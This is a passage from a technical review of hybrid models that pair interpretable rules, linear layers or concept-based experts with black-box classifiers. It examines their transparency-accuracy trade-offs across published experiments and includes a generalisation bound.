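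A region can also contain many errors that no rule can correct. One of Pan and colleagues' companion lists predicts delinquency among young people. Its first rule covers 84% of cases and is as accurate on them as the black box. In the other three regions, the black box is wrong on 29% to 33% of cases, but the rules are wrong on 34% to 48%. Some of these outcomes may be unpredictable from the survey answers.

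Changes in the population can turn a good correction into a source of errors. Suppose h predicts heart disease for 100 patients covered by a rule that predicts no disease, and 70 of h's predictions are false alarms. The rule makes 30 errors instead of 70. If the hospital starts to receive sicker patients and only 40 of the next 100 predictions are false alarms, the rule makes 60 errors instead of 40. To notice this, staff need to keep running h on the inputs that the rules cover and record its predictions without using them. Once the true labels arrive, they can count again how many of h's errors the rules correct and how many new ones they introduce. If staff stop running h on these inputs, they can still measure the rules' accuracy but can't tell whether it is better than h's.

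Updating the black box can make a correction harmful as well as unnecessary. If an update fixed all 14 of h's errors among rule C's 20 inputs, the rule's three errors would all be new ones. A rule can't add more errors than it makes, so an accurate rule is safer than one that is only more accurate than h. A rule that is wrong on 40% of a region's inputs can be useful while h is wrong on 60% of them, but after an update it could add up to 40 errors per 100 inputs.

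Reversing whatever h predicts is even riskier. In rule C's region, reversal would leave six errors with the old h, but 17 if an update reduced h's own errors there to three. With two categories, it is safer to reverse only one label. A rule that changes "disease" to "no disease" and leaves "no disease" alone always outputs "no disease", so updating h cannot change the rule's error rate.

Some of the methods adapt to updates automatically. With a confidence threshold, the rules decide fewer cases as h becomes more confident, which helps if the confidence is justified. Daly and colleagues' system keeps a user's edit after retraining but leaves the model's prediction unchanged where it already matches the edited rule. They also suggest tracking how often the hard and soft versions disagree. If the black box keeps rejecting applicants who qualify under the new policy, even after the system has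 adjusted their age, the model may be too outdated to patch and need retraining.

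## Linear and concept-based layers in place of rules

A rule cannot let a strong sign of disease make up for a weak one. The 61-year-old patient missed the cholesterol rule by 14 mg/dl, and would still have missed it with three coloured vessels instead of one. A weighted sum of features can let one sign offset another, and Wang and Lin's hybrid linear model uses such a sum in place of rules. Images need a bigger change, because a reader cannot make sense of a rule about raw pixels.

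### A weighted sum with two thresholds

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, s(x). An ordinary linear classifier compares the score with one threshold. The hybrid linear model has a lower threshold θ₋ and an upper threshold θ₊:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{positive} & \text{if } s(x) \ge \theta_+, \\ \text{negative} & \text{if } s(x) \le \theta_-, \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

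An invented linear model for heart disease adds 0.02 points per mg/dl of cholesterol and one point per coloured vessel, with thresholds of 4.5 and 6. The 58-year-old scores 0.02 × 260 + 2 = 7.2, so the model predicts disease. The 52-year-old scores 4.2 if no vessel is coloured, so the model predicts no disease. The 61-year-old scores 5.4, which is between the thresholds, so h decides. With a cholesterol level of 250 or a second coloured vessel, this patient would have reached the upper threshold, and the linear model would have predicted disease without h.

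The black box handles inputs whose scores fall between the two thresholds, where a linear classifier makes most of its mistakes. The linear layer can handle only inputs that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, so it could not pick out a small group like rule C's 20 inputs if their scores lay in the middle.

### Why the training problem is convex

Suppose h predicts disease for a patient. The wrapped model also predicts disease if the score is above θ₊, where the linear layer makes the prediction, or in the band, where h does. It predicts no disease only if the score is θ₋ or less, so for this patient it is an ordinary linear classifier with the threshold θ₋. If h predicts no disease, the wrapped model is likewise a linear classifier, but with the threshold θ₊.

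Since h's predictions don't change during training, the effective threshold for each example is known in advance. Let y be 1 for disease and −1 for no disease. The prediction is right when y(s − θ) is positive, where θ is the effective threshold. Wang and Lin replace the error count with a loss φ that shrinks as y(s − θ) grows, such as the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y(s − θ)). They then minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{h(x)=1} \varphi\big(y(s-\theta_-)\big) + \sum_{h(x)=-1} \varphi\big(y(s-\theta_+)\big)\right] + \lambda \sum_j |w_j| + \beta(\theta_+ - \theta_-).$$

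Here λ penalizes the size of the weights w, which pushes many of them to zero, and β penalizes the width of the band. Each loss is a convex function of a quantity that is linear in the weights and thresholds, and both penalties are convex, so the whole objective is convex and every local minimum is a global minimum.

The three patients show how the losses work, with invented predictions and labels.

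| Patient | Score | h predicts | Effective threshold | True label | y(s − θ) | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 7.2 | No disease | 6 | Disease | 1.2 | 0 |
| 52 | 4.2 | No disease | 6 | No disease | 1.8 | 0 |
| 61 | 5.4 | Disease | 4.5 | No disease | −0.9 | 1.9 |

The linear layer corrects h's error on the 58-year-old but not its error on the 61-year-old. Raising θ₋ from 4.5 to 5.5 would correct that error too and reduce the patient's loss to 0.9. It would also narrow the band, but it would not affect the other two patients, whose losses depend on θ₊. In a real dataset, raising θ₋ would increase the loss on patients whom h correctly predicts to have disease and who score below about 6.5.

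Wang and Lin trained linear layers faster than rule sets. On the census data, a linear layer took about one minute and a rule set took 11 minutes. On police stop-and-frisk data, the times were two and a half minutes and 42 minutes.

However, this method optimizes a substitute objective. The width of the band is only a rough guide to T, because T depends on how many people have scores inside the band. Halving all the weights and both thresholds would halve the width without changing any predictions. Exact search for rules, by contrast, counts the actual errors and transparency.

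An overfitted black box is also a problem here. If h makes no training errors, zero weights with thresholds of −1 and 1 bring the hinge loss to zero. Every score is then 0, so every input goes to h, and only β favors solutions in which the linear layer handles any inputs.

In one of Wang and Lin's models for the census data, the linear layer handles 39.0% of cases and the black box, AdaBoost, handles the rest. The combined model is 86.1% accurate, compared with 85.6% for AdaBoost alone. The linear score rises with years of education and is lower for people whose highest qualification is a high-school diploma. These two features overlap, so a reader who looks at only one of their weights will misjudge the effect of schooling.

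### Linear competitors for several categories

Rafique, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency Promotion with Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, extend the idea to any number of categories. Each category k has its own weighted sum, sₖ, and a margin, θₖ. It claims an input if its score beats every rival's by at least that margin:

$$s_k(x) - s_j(x) \ge \theta_k \quad \text{for every } j \ne k.$$

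If no category wins clearly, the wrapped model returns h's prediction. On a training example that h classifies correctly, the wrapped model can therefore be wrong only if an incorrect category wins clearly, and on one that h misclassifies, it is right only if the correct category wins clearly. The loss encodes these two requirements, and the optimization problem is again convex.

With two categories, this is the hybrid linear model in another form. The difference between the two scores is a weighted sum. The first category's margin is θ₊, and the second's is −θ₋. If the scores include a constant term, the two losses are identical.

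In their main example, Rafique and colleagues predicted which of five illness categories applied to young children in an Indian health survey, after resampling the data to balance the categories. A random forest alone was 66.0% accurate. With five linear competitors in front of it, accuracy was 66.4% and T was 77.7%. In an earlier version of the paper, *Model-Agnostic Linear Competitors*, Rafique, Wang and Lin (2019) count 26 non-zero weights across the five linear models. Three decision trees were 62% to 63% accurate, with 46 to 84 rules each.

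One child in the survey first received animal or formula milk at 25 months, compared with an average of 4.3 months. The model correctly predicted an acute respiratory infection, mainly because of this late start. The weights don't show that starting this milk late causes infections, because families that differ in feeding may also differ in income or housing.

### From pixels to named concepts

A rule such as "pixel 4,017 is brighter than 120" can fail when a bird moves slightly in the frame. Researchers therefore use concepts, which are named attributes that people understand, such as "grey legs" or "solid belly pattern". A concept bottleneck model first predicts the concepts in an image and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. This can reduce accuracy. On photographs of 200 bird species, a standard version was 65% accurate, compared with 88% for an ordinary network.

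In *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead start from the trained network and move its work to interpretable models step by step, a method they call "route, interpret, repeat".

1. Keep the network's early layers fixed, and train a detector for each concept on their output. Discard any concept whose detector scores below 0.7 on validation data.
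2. Train a selector and an "expert" together. The selector looks at the predicted concepts and decides whether the expert should answer. The expert is a small network whose predictions can be turned into logic formulas over the concepts.
3. Retrain the original network's last layers on what the expert failed to capture, concentrating on the images it did not take. This is the new black box, called the residual.
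4. Repeat with the residual until the experts cover at least 90% of the images or the residual's accuracy falls below 70%.

Unlike a rule layer, this method needs access to the black box's internals. It also trains the experts mainly to imitate the network. Ghosh and colleagues put a weight of 0.9 or 0.99 on matching the network's output and only the remainder on matching the true label, so training does little to make the experts correct the network's mistakes.

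### What each stage kept

For the birds, Ghosh and colleagues trained six experts, each with a target share of at least 20%. The targets add up to 120% because each selector's share is an average over all training images, including those that earlier experts have taken. To detect effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays, they set targets of 60%, 20% and 15% for three experts.

After the first stage on the birds, the expert and the residual together were about 92% accurate, the same as the original vision transformer, but the residual supplied most of the correct answers. With each further stage, the experts' contribution grew and the residual's accuracy fell. The original network also did poorly on the images left at the end.

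The next table gives the final results. The first four rows show accuracy, and the last three show AUROC, the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one.

| Task and network | Black box alone | Share answered by experts | Experts on that share | Experts plus final residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-101 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Birds, vision transformer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
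| Animals, ResNet-101 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Animals, vision transformer | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions, new dataset | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Effusion | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the experts don't compromise the black box's performance. But they compare the experts' results on the easier images with the black box's results on all of them. In the fair comparison, between the second column and the last, the wrapped model scores 0.02 to 0.05 lower than the black box on every task.

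In the first row, the experts are 86% accurate on the nine-tenths of the images they cover, and the residual must be right on about two-thirds of the remaining tenth. If the original network does as well as the residual on that tenth, it is about 90% accurate on the images the experts cover. Most of the loss in accuracy would then come from the images the experts cover.

The method did better in *Distilling BlackBox to Interpretable models for Efficient Transfer Learning* (Ghosh, Yu and Batmanghelich, 2023), which studied five chest conditions using 107 concepts extracted automatically from radiology reports. The experts covered 90% to 97% of the test images. With the final residual included, AUROC fell by only 0.01 for effusion, pneumonia and pneumothorax.

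Readable concepts can also show that a network relies on irrelevant cues. In a test with artificial backgrounds, a network learned to recognize waterbirds partly by the water behind them. It correctly classified 96% of waterbirds shown on water but 67% of those shown on land. The formula for one misclassified waterbird included "forest", which revealed that the network was using the background. After Ghosh and colleagues removed the background information from the network and trained new experts, accuracy was 89% to 91% in both settings.

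### Newer designs

More recent methods still tend to separate the routing from the explanation. *MoRE-LLM* (2025) combines a black box with rules that a large language model helps adapt, but a separate gating model decides whether to use the black box or the rules. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) lets experts use weighted sums or algebraic expressions over concepts. Its algebraic experts improved accuracy by up to 65% over Boolean logic when there were many concepts. The selector is still a black box, which the paper lists as a limitation.

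Other designs add a residual to every prediction instead of using it only for difficult inputs, so no prediction comes from named concepts alone. One such model was slightly more accurate than the experts plus final residual on six of the seven tasks above. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a version in which a human correction to a concept also updates the related parts of the residual.

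*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes how a residual trained alongside an interpretable model may fit the labels so quickly that the interpretable model stops learning. The remedy is to prevent the residual's errors from influencing the interpretable model, which then learns exactly as it would alone.

### What a reader gets from each form

| | Matched rule | Weighted sum | Formula over concepts |
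|---|---|---|---|
| What the reader sees | A few conditions | Weights, a total and a threshold | Concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not" |
| What sends an input to the readable part | The same conditions | The same total | In Ghosh and colleagues' method, a neural network |
| What the reader has to trust | The recorded features | The recorded features | The concept detectors |

A short weighted sum can be rewritten as rules. In the two-feature heart model, the score reaches 6 when cholesterol is at least 300 with no coloured vessels, 250 with one, 200 with two, or 150 with three. These four rules describe every positive answer the linear layer gives. With 26 weights, the list would be far too long, so the reader has to calculate the weighted sum instead.

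Some people can't read a linear model or don't want to. Rafique and colleagues taught 71 people to read one and asked them to classify a case with it. Ten failed, though some may not have been paying attention. Among the others, fewer favored the linear model when it had 15 non-zero weights instead of five, and the drop was mostly among people without technical training.

Formulas over concepts can be long too. For one seabird, the experts built on ResNet-101 needed 80 concepts on average to explain a correct prediction, while those built on the vision transformer needed six. Ghosh and colleagues build each formula by keeping only the most influential concepts and checking that the expert's prediction for that image stays the same. The formula is not guaranteed to be a sufficient explanation, because another image could satisfy it but differ in the omitted concepts, and so get a different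 label or go to a different expert.

The detected concepts may also be wrong. If a formula uses three concepts and each detector is right 90% of the time, all three are right for about 73% of images, assuming independent errors. At 70% accuracy, this falls to about 34%. The label may still be correct when a concept is wrong, and the person then gets a false explanation for it.

Wrongly predicted concepts also cause many wrong labels. When Ghosh and colleagues replaced 20 predicted concepts with their true values for the harder bird images, the accuracy of the experts built on the vision transformer rose from 91% to 96%, eliminating more than half of their errors.

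A patient cannot check a finding on an X-ray the way a birdwatcher can check "grey legs" against a photograph. *Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2024) suggests restricting each detector to a chosen part of the image or a few of the input features. A leg-colour detector that sees only the legs could not infer the colour from the background, though it could still get the colour wrong.

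## Accuracy and transparency in experiments

Wang published the first experiments on free transparency in 2019, using four tables of structured data and a set of Yelp reviews. For each table, Wang trained a random forest and two models that build many small trees in sequence, AdaBoost and XGBoost. The black box for the reviews was an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. Wang used 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing, then learned rule sets with many values of λ and β and reported the largest T achieved without reducing accuracy.

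| Dataset | Examples | Always predicting the more common label | Black boxes | Free transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.89–0.91 |
| Juvenile delinquency | 4,023 | 0.86 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.61–0.82 |
| Reoffending | 11,645 | Not reported | 0.69–0.74 | 0.65–0.82 |
| Yelp reviews | 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 100,000 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.10–0.26 |

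Three values in the third column, which is not Wang's, follow from the class counts of the public datasets (for diabetes, counting readmission at any time). The juvenile value follows from a table of rules that Pan and colleagues published for the same survey.

The credit card results look less impressive because the black boxes are only four percentage points more accurate than a program that predicts "no default" for everyone. The black box h already gives most customers that answer, so a rule can give the same answer to a large group of them without losing accuracy. On the diabetes data, the black boxes gain ten points over a constant prediction, and the rules could cover at most about a quarter of the patients. The Yelp reviews don't fit this pattern, since the LSTM gains 26 points and rules can still cover 43% of the cases.

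### What the free rules look like

The first rule in Pan and colleagues' juvenile list predicts no delinquency. It covers 84% of the young people and is right for 93.3% of those, the same accuracy as the black box. Out of 1,000 young people, about 140 become delinquent, including about 56 whom the rule covers and therefore misses. The black box makes as many errors on the group the rule covers, so if it identifies some of the 56, it must also raise an equal number of false alarms. Using the rule doesn't reduce accuracy, but a youth service looking for children at risk might still prefer the black box.

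As printed, the rule applies to young people who have been attacked with a weapon, which is very unlikely to be true of 84% of them. Wang's rule for the same survey has the opposite condition, so the printed condition is probably a mistake.

The Yelp model labels a review positive if it contains any of ten words such as "amazing", "delicious" or "good". Otherwise, it labels the review negative if it contains any of nine words such as "bland", "slow" or "wasnt". The LSTM classifies the remaining reviews. A review complaining that the food "wasn't good" is therefore labeled positive because it contains "good". Wang's table lists two rules for this model, but each word is a rule under the method's own definition, so there are 19. The LSTM was also a weak baseline, because 800 short reviews are very little data for training such a network from scratch.

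Wang and Lin tried a harder text problem in 2021, predicting whether Yelp users would mark a review of a doctor as useful. The 25,901 reviews were split almost evenly between the two labels. With XGBoost as the black box, one wrapped model classified 60.5% of the test reviews correctly at T = 0.65, about ten points better than guessing. One of its rules predicts "useful" if the review contains "age" but not "worth", which is easy to apply, though it is hard to see why it should work.

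### Choosing a model on the test data

Wang measured the accuracy of all the rule sets on the test data and seems to have picked the most transparent one that matched the black box there. This overstates how much transparency is possible without losing accuracy, because some models match the black box by luck. The Yelp test set had only 200 reviews. If the wrapped model and the LSTM gave different answers on 30 of them, chance alone would typically shift the difference in accuracy by 2.7 points. A wrapped model that was really 2.7 points less accurate would then have about a one in six chance of appearing at least as accurate as the LSTM, and Wang tried many models. Luck matters much less for the credit card test set, which had 6,000 customers.

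Ferry and colleagues avoided the problem in 2023 by setting aside separate validation and test data, each 20% of the dataset. They used the validation data to discard every model that another model beat on both accuracy and transparency, then measured the remaining models on the test data. They repeated this for five random splits and three types of black box. On the Adult Income census data (48,842 people) and the much larger ACS Employment data, HybridCORELS reached a transparency (T) of about 0.7 with the same accuracy as the black box alone, for all three types. Gaining transparency without losing accuracy therefore doesn't depend on picking models that scored well by chance. On the COMPAS data, some models with a rule layer were more accurate than the black box alone.

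They also ran Hybrid Rule Sets on the same data. In their employment example, it reached 72.8% accuracy at T = 0.64, both somewhat lower than for the four-rule list from HybridCORELS-Post.

Pan and colleagues scored the whole accuracy-transparency curve by the area under it, so they didn't have to choose a single model. If a list covers every input, this area is its average accuracy over all levels of T. They compared Companion Rule Lists with two methods that learn without h, CORELS and Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists (SBRL), on eight datasets with three black boxes each. Companion Rule Lists had the largest area in 21 of the 24 comparisons, and SBRL had the largest in the other three, all on data about shopping coupons. With a random forest as the black box, the area for Companion Rule Lists was on average 0.015 larger than for CORELS and 0.008 larger than for SBRL.

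These differences are hard to interpret because the methods were tuned differently. Pan and colleagues tuned their own method on the training data to maximize the area. They tuned the other two on the test data, which gave those methods an unfair advantage, but for accuracy at T = 1 rather than for the area. They also ran short of memory on three datasets and limited SBRL to rules with one condition there, while their own rules could have two.

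A single rule that gives everyone the more common label is again a useful baseline, with T = 1. On the juvenile data, its curve would run straight from about 0.89 to 0.86, with an area of about 0.877. The areas for SBRL, CORELS and Companion Rule Lists were 0.884, 0.887 and 0.898, so even the best method was only about 0.02 better than a rule that ignores all the survey answers.

### Two applications

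In Wang's medical crowdfunding study, the rules had less information than the black box. The data covered 51,228 campaigns, and the task was to predict which would raise less than 10% of their target. The neural network used the first week of activity and was 96% accurate. Adding seven rules based only on facts known at launch lowered accuracy to 77%, with the rules handling 82% of campaigns (T = 0.82). If the network stayed 96% accurate on the campaigns it still handled, the rules were right on about 73% of theirs.

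Much of this loss may come from the timing rather than the rules, because donations in the first week must be a strong predictor of whether a campaign will reach 10% of its target. Measuring how much accuracy is lost to the rules themselves would require a network restricted to the launch facts. Wang also doesn't report what share of campaigns failed, so it is unclear how much better 73% is than a constant forecast.

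Some of the rules look suspicious. One predicts failure for every campaign launched in June, and the data end in June 2018. Campaigns launched in that last month may have had too little time to raise money before the data were collected, so the rule may reflect the cutoff date rather than a real pattern in fundraising. Another rule predicts failure for every launch before the 18th of the month. This makes redundant a third rule that applies only to launches before the 6th that also meet two other conditions. The penalty λ should have removed the redundant rule, so one of the two is probably misprinted.

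Wang and Lin's main application was predicting whether 12,907 patients would develop cardiovascular disease over ten years, which 8.5% of them did. They trained three black boxes on 80% of the patients and kept the one with the highest AUROC on the test set, a random forest with 0.766. Choosing the model on the test data probably made little difference, since AdaBoost reached 0.763.

They present a wrapped model with five rules, 19 conditions and T = 0.51, and report its accuracy as 74%. Predicting "no disease" for everyone would be 91.5% accurate, so the figure is probably an AUROC of 0.74, since they use AUROC in the rest of the study. That constant prediction would have an AUROC of 0.5.

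The rules make more sense as risk groups than as yes-or-no predictions.

| Group (main conditions) | Share of patients | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, recent medication for high blood pressure, high level of a clotting protein | 3% | 29% |
| Diastolic pressure of at least 76, high waist-to-hip ratio, no plaque seen in the neck artery | 20% | 13% |
| No hypertension, high level of a protein found in "good" cholesterol | 21% | 3% |
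| Never smoked, systolic pressure below 114, eats dark bread | 10% | 2% |
| No hypertension, few or no cigarettes, low waist-to-hip ratio, high "good" cholesterol | 11% | 1% |

The top two are the model's positive rules, but 71% and 87% of the patients in these groups stay healthy, so simply predicting disease would be wrong for most of them. It is still useful for a patient to know that their risk is 29% or 1%, compared with the average of 8.5%.

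Wang and Lin also trained a Lasso, a linear model that sets many weights to zero. With 19 non-zero weights, it covered every patient and had a higher AUROC than some of the wrapped models. They conclude that users who accept a weighted sum have no reason to choose those wrapped models. Users who find the arithmetic too complicated may still want them.

### Thirteen datasets with a fixed tolerance

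Frost and colleagues ran a broader comparison in 2024. For each dataset, they used cross-validation to pick the best black box from among neural networks, gradient-boosted trees, support vector machines and single decision trees. They limited the extra error on validation data to 0.005, as described earlier, and averaged the test results over ten random splits.

| Dataset | Examples | Black box alone | Wrapped model | T | Rules |
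|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 270 | 0.821 | 0.819 | 0.124 | 1 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 351 | 0.946 | 0.948 | 0.175 | 1 |
| Breast cancer | 683 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.801 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 769 | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.626 | 4 |
| Mammography | 961 | 0.796 | 0.791 | 0.953 | 15 |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.541 | 2 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.956 | 0.944 | 0.906 | 20 |
| COMPAS | 6,907 | 0.668 | 0.666 | 0.999 | 15 |
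| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.265 | 1 |
| FICO credit risk | 10,459 | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.984 | 28 |
| Census income | 32,561 | 0.840 | 0.835 | 0.896 | 21 |
| Bank marketing | 41,188 | 0.899 | 0.898 | 0.991 | 9 |
| Bank marketing, second version | 41,188 | 0.917 | 0.911 | 0.666 | 14 |

The mean T is about 0.69 and the median is 0.80. Frost and colleagues report a mean and median accuracy loss of 0.002. The median is correct, but the losses in the table add up to 0.040, so the mean is 0.003.

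Both numbers are small, but the loss is small by design, because the method stops adding rules when it passes 0.005. The experiment measures how much transparency the method can achieve with a loss of that size.

A small loss of accuracy can also matter more than it seems. On the spam data, the error rate rises from 4.4% to 5.6%, so over a quarter more emails are misclassified. In the bank data, 88.7% of customers turn the offer down, so always predicting "no" would be right 88.7% of the time. In the second version, the black box is three percentage points more accurate than that, and using the rules loses a fifth of this gain.

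### Is the black box still needed?

On the COMPAS, bank and FICO data, the rules answer 98% to almost 100% of the cases and lose at most 0.2 points of accuracy, so it is reasonable to ask why anyone should keep the black box. On COMPAS, it would handle about seven of the 6,907 people, and giving them a fixed answer instead could change accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Doing the same could change accuracy by at most 0.9 points on the first bank dataset and 1.6 on FICO, and the real changes would almost certainly be smaller.

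For these datasets the objection succeeds, as Rudin would expect.

Later results were similar. In 2026, Heile and colleagues compared single sparse decision trees with XGBoost. The trees were less accurate by 0.4 points on bank marketing data and 0.6 points on the FICO data, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

The comparison is closer on the census income data. Wang and Lin's wrapped model with two rules had T = 0.72 and was 85.0% accurate, compared with 85.6% for AdaBoost alone. But a C4.5 decision tree with fewer than 30 leaves was also 85.0% accurate in their experiments, without a black box. The wrapped model is better only for someone who prefers two rules to a tree of that size and accepts that more than a quarter of the people get no reason for their prediction.

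Several of the datasets with low transparency are weak evidence against the objection, though they seem to be the natural reply to it. The heart disease data have only 270 patients. If 54 of them were used for validation, a single extra error would lower accuracy by 1.9 points and exceed the tolerance, so the method had to stop almost immediately. The ionosphere data are nearly as small. On the mushroom data, the black box that cross-validation selected was itself a decision tree. Frost and colleagues also tested a version that uses a tree instead of the rule list, and its 15 leaves covered every mushroom without an error. On the second bank dataset, the tree version covered everyone and was 91.3% accurate, better than the rule list on both measures, though it needed 32 leaves instead of 14 rules.

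Low transparency can therefore mean that the dataset is small or that the rules have the wrong form. Showing that a black box is needed requires comparing it with a good interpretable model on the same data. Wang and Lin's coupon data do show this need, since AdaBoost was 77.4% accurate and the best of eight interpretable models reached 67.8%. As T rose, the accuracy of the wrapped models fell steadily from the start.

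### Harder datasets and newer experiments

Heile and colleagues ran the broadest check so far, using 25 datasets and five random splits of each. The table shows seven of the datasets. The middle column gives the results for their sequence of trees, which passes at most 25% of the inputs to XGBoost.

| Dataset | Single tree | Trees in sequence, then XGBoost | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.909 |
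| FICO credit risk | 0.705 | 0.706 | 0.712 |
| Census income | 0.860 | 0.867 | 0.870 |
| California housing | 0.889 | 0.910 | 0.910 |
| Spam | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.953 |
| Wine | 0.834 | 0.879 | 0.886 |
| Rl | 0.761 | 0.797 | 0.828 |

On the last four datasets, XGBoost is two to seven points better than a single tree, which is a reason to keep it. On the housing data, the wrapped model recovers nearly all of that difference while the trees answer at least three-quarters of the cases. On Rl it recovers only about half. The owner of a fixed black box could not expect quite the same results, because Heile and colleagues retrain XGBoost for the inputs it will receive.

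They also reran Hybrid Rule Sets, both versions of HybridCORELS, and Frost and colleagues' method. To come within two points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets, each of these older methods had to leave more than half of the inputs to the black box on the hardest datasets. Their own method had to leave about 40%. The T of 0.7 to 0.9 reported earlier with little or no loss of accuracy is therefore typical of easier datasets, and a new user cannot count on reaching it.

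In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, raising the minimum T from 0.25 to 0.75 lowered test accuracy by an average of 1.4 to 2.1 points over 15 datasets, depending on how the tree was built. The paper's overall score uses the model that did best on the test data at each level of transparency, so it is probably a little too high, as Wang's results were.

The same paper tests a harder problem, naming which of 200 bird species a photograph shows. A tree with up to eight questions about 112 concepts either names the bird or passes the photograph to Inception v3, an image network. At T = 0.57, the wrapped model was as accurate as a concept bottleneck model whose final stage has about 60,000 parameters. This result is useful, but it is not free transparency in the sense used for the other datasets, because the comparison is with a concept model, which is usually easier to match than an unrestricted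 network such as Inception v3.

The black boxes in most of these studies are also getting old. XGBoost dates from 2016, and Heile and colleagues still used it as their main comparison model ten years later. Newer models such as TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on many artificial tables, can be more accurate on small datasets. If such a model replaced XGBoost and the rules stayed the same, every case inside Ω that it got right and XGBoost got wrong would lower the rules' accuracy relative to the black box, and free transparency would fall. On noisy data such as COMPAS, where very different models reach about the same accuracy, a stronger black box would probably change little.

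## Whether a rule layer improves generalisation

On the COMPAS data, some models with a rule layer were more accurate on new cases than the black box alone. One possible reason is that the rules corrected some of the black box's errors. Ferry and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that using a simpler model for some inputs may improve generalisation.

A model generalises well when it is about as accurate on new inputs as on its training examples. It overfits when it also learns quirks of the training examples, such as mislabelled cases, that will not recur in new data. Regularisation means restricting a model to reduce overfitting.

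### The coloured squares

Ferry and colleagues illustrate the argument with a board of 36 squares, where a model assigns each square one of two colours. A complex model can colour every square separately, so there are 2³⁶ possible models, or about 69 billion. If a simple model takes over the 16 squares in the middle and gives each two-by-two block a single colour, the four blocks allow 2⁴ colourings and the 20 squares around them allow 2²⁰, so there are 2²⁴ possible wrapped models, or about 17 million.

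Having fewer models to choose from helps generalisation because a bad model is then less likely to fit the training examples by luck. A model with an error rate above ε gets N random examples all right with probability at most e^(−εN). If there are K models, the chance that at least one bad model gets all N right is at most K·e^(−εN). To keep this bound below 5% for ε = 0.1, a learner needs 280 examples with 2³⁶ models but only 197 with 2²⁴.

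The same effect appears with noisy labels, where a simple model helps only if it suits the region it takes over. Suppose each small square has three examples and each label has a 10% chance of being wrong. A learner that colours every square by majority vote gets 2.8% of them wrong. If all four squares in a block have the same true colour, pooling their 12 examples lowers this to 0.03%. But if one of the four has the other colour, a single colour for the block is wrong on a quarter of it, however many examples there are.

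The count of 2²⁴ also depends on the learner knowing which 16 squares to simplify. A four-by-four area fits on the board in nine positions, and a learner who has to find the right one needs about 22 more examples.

### The theorem

Ferry and colleagues turn this argument into a theorem about two parts learned together. Let K_h be the number of black boxes the learner can choose from and K_r the number of rule layers, which is usually far smaller. T is now the probability that a new input falls in Ω. The theorem assumes that some wrapped model never makes a mistake, so the learner can always find one with no training errors. If the learner knows the right region Ω in advance, the chosen model has a true error rate above ε with a probability of at most

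$$B = K_h\left[(T + (1-T)e^{-\varepsilon})^N - T^N\right] + K_r\left[(1-T + Te^{-\varepsilon})^N - (1-T)^N\right] + T^N + (1-T)^N.$$

The proof starts from the fact that the wrapped model's error rate is a weighted average of the black box's error rate outside Ω and the rules' error rate inside it. If the average is above ε, at least one of the two must be above ε. Suppose m of the N examples fall inside Ω. They test the rules, and the other N − m test the black box. By the same reasoning as for the squares, the chance that some bad black box or some bad rule layer passes all its tests is at most

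$$K_h e^{-\varepsilon(N-m)} + K_r e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

The number m depends on where the random examples fall, and averaging over it gives the two bracketed terms of B. The first bracket is for the black box. Each example falls inside Ω with probability T, where it doesn't test the black box, or falls outside, where a bad black box passes with probability at most e^(−ε). The second bracket is the corresponding term for the rules. The last two terms cover the cases where all the examples fall on one side, which leaves one part untested and counts as a failure in the theorem. The brackets subtract T^N and (1 − T)^N so that these cases don't count twice.

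If the learner also has to find Ω, the bound becomes the sum of B over every candidate region. For a rule layer, this sum can have up to 331 million terms when each region uses four of 300 candidate rules.

### The transparency at which the bound is tightest

When T is close to 0 or 1, one of the two parts is tested on few examples, and B is large. The bound is tightest at some value in between. Ferry and colleagues call this transparency the "sweet spot" and locate it by measuring the area under B for ε from 0 to 1. In their example, the simple model is a decision tree of depth at most three over 200 yes-or-no features, which gives K_r ≈ 3.11 × 10¹⁸. They find that the best transparency falls as the black box becomes more complex, because a complex model needs more examples outside Ω to avoid overfitting. It rises with the amount of data, because a smaller share of a larger dataset is enough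 for the black box.

Fixing one small value of ε makes both effects easy to see. B is then smallest roughly where its two main terms are equal, at

$$T \approx \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\ln(K_h/K_r)}{2\varepsilon N}.$$

With ε = 0.1 and K_h a thousand times K_r, the best transparency is about 0.465 for 1,000 examples and 0.483 for 2,000. Making K_h another thousand times larger lowers the value for 2,000 examples to 0.465.

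By this formula, the best transparency never exceeds one half when K_h is larger than K_r. Yet rule layers on the two census datasets reached T = 0.7 without losing accuracy. The formula does not account for how well simple rules suit the data, so it cannot predict a good T for a particular dataset. Ferry and colleagues warn against using their exact values and recommend trying many levels of transparency instead.

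### What the theorem cannot show

The theorem assumes a perfect model, so it does not apply to most of the data in this field. On COMPAS, even good models are wrong about a third of the time. The theorem also requires the true value of T, which a user can only estimate, and Ferry and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is loose.

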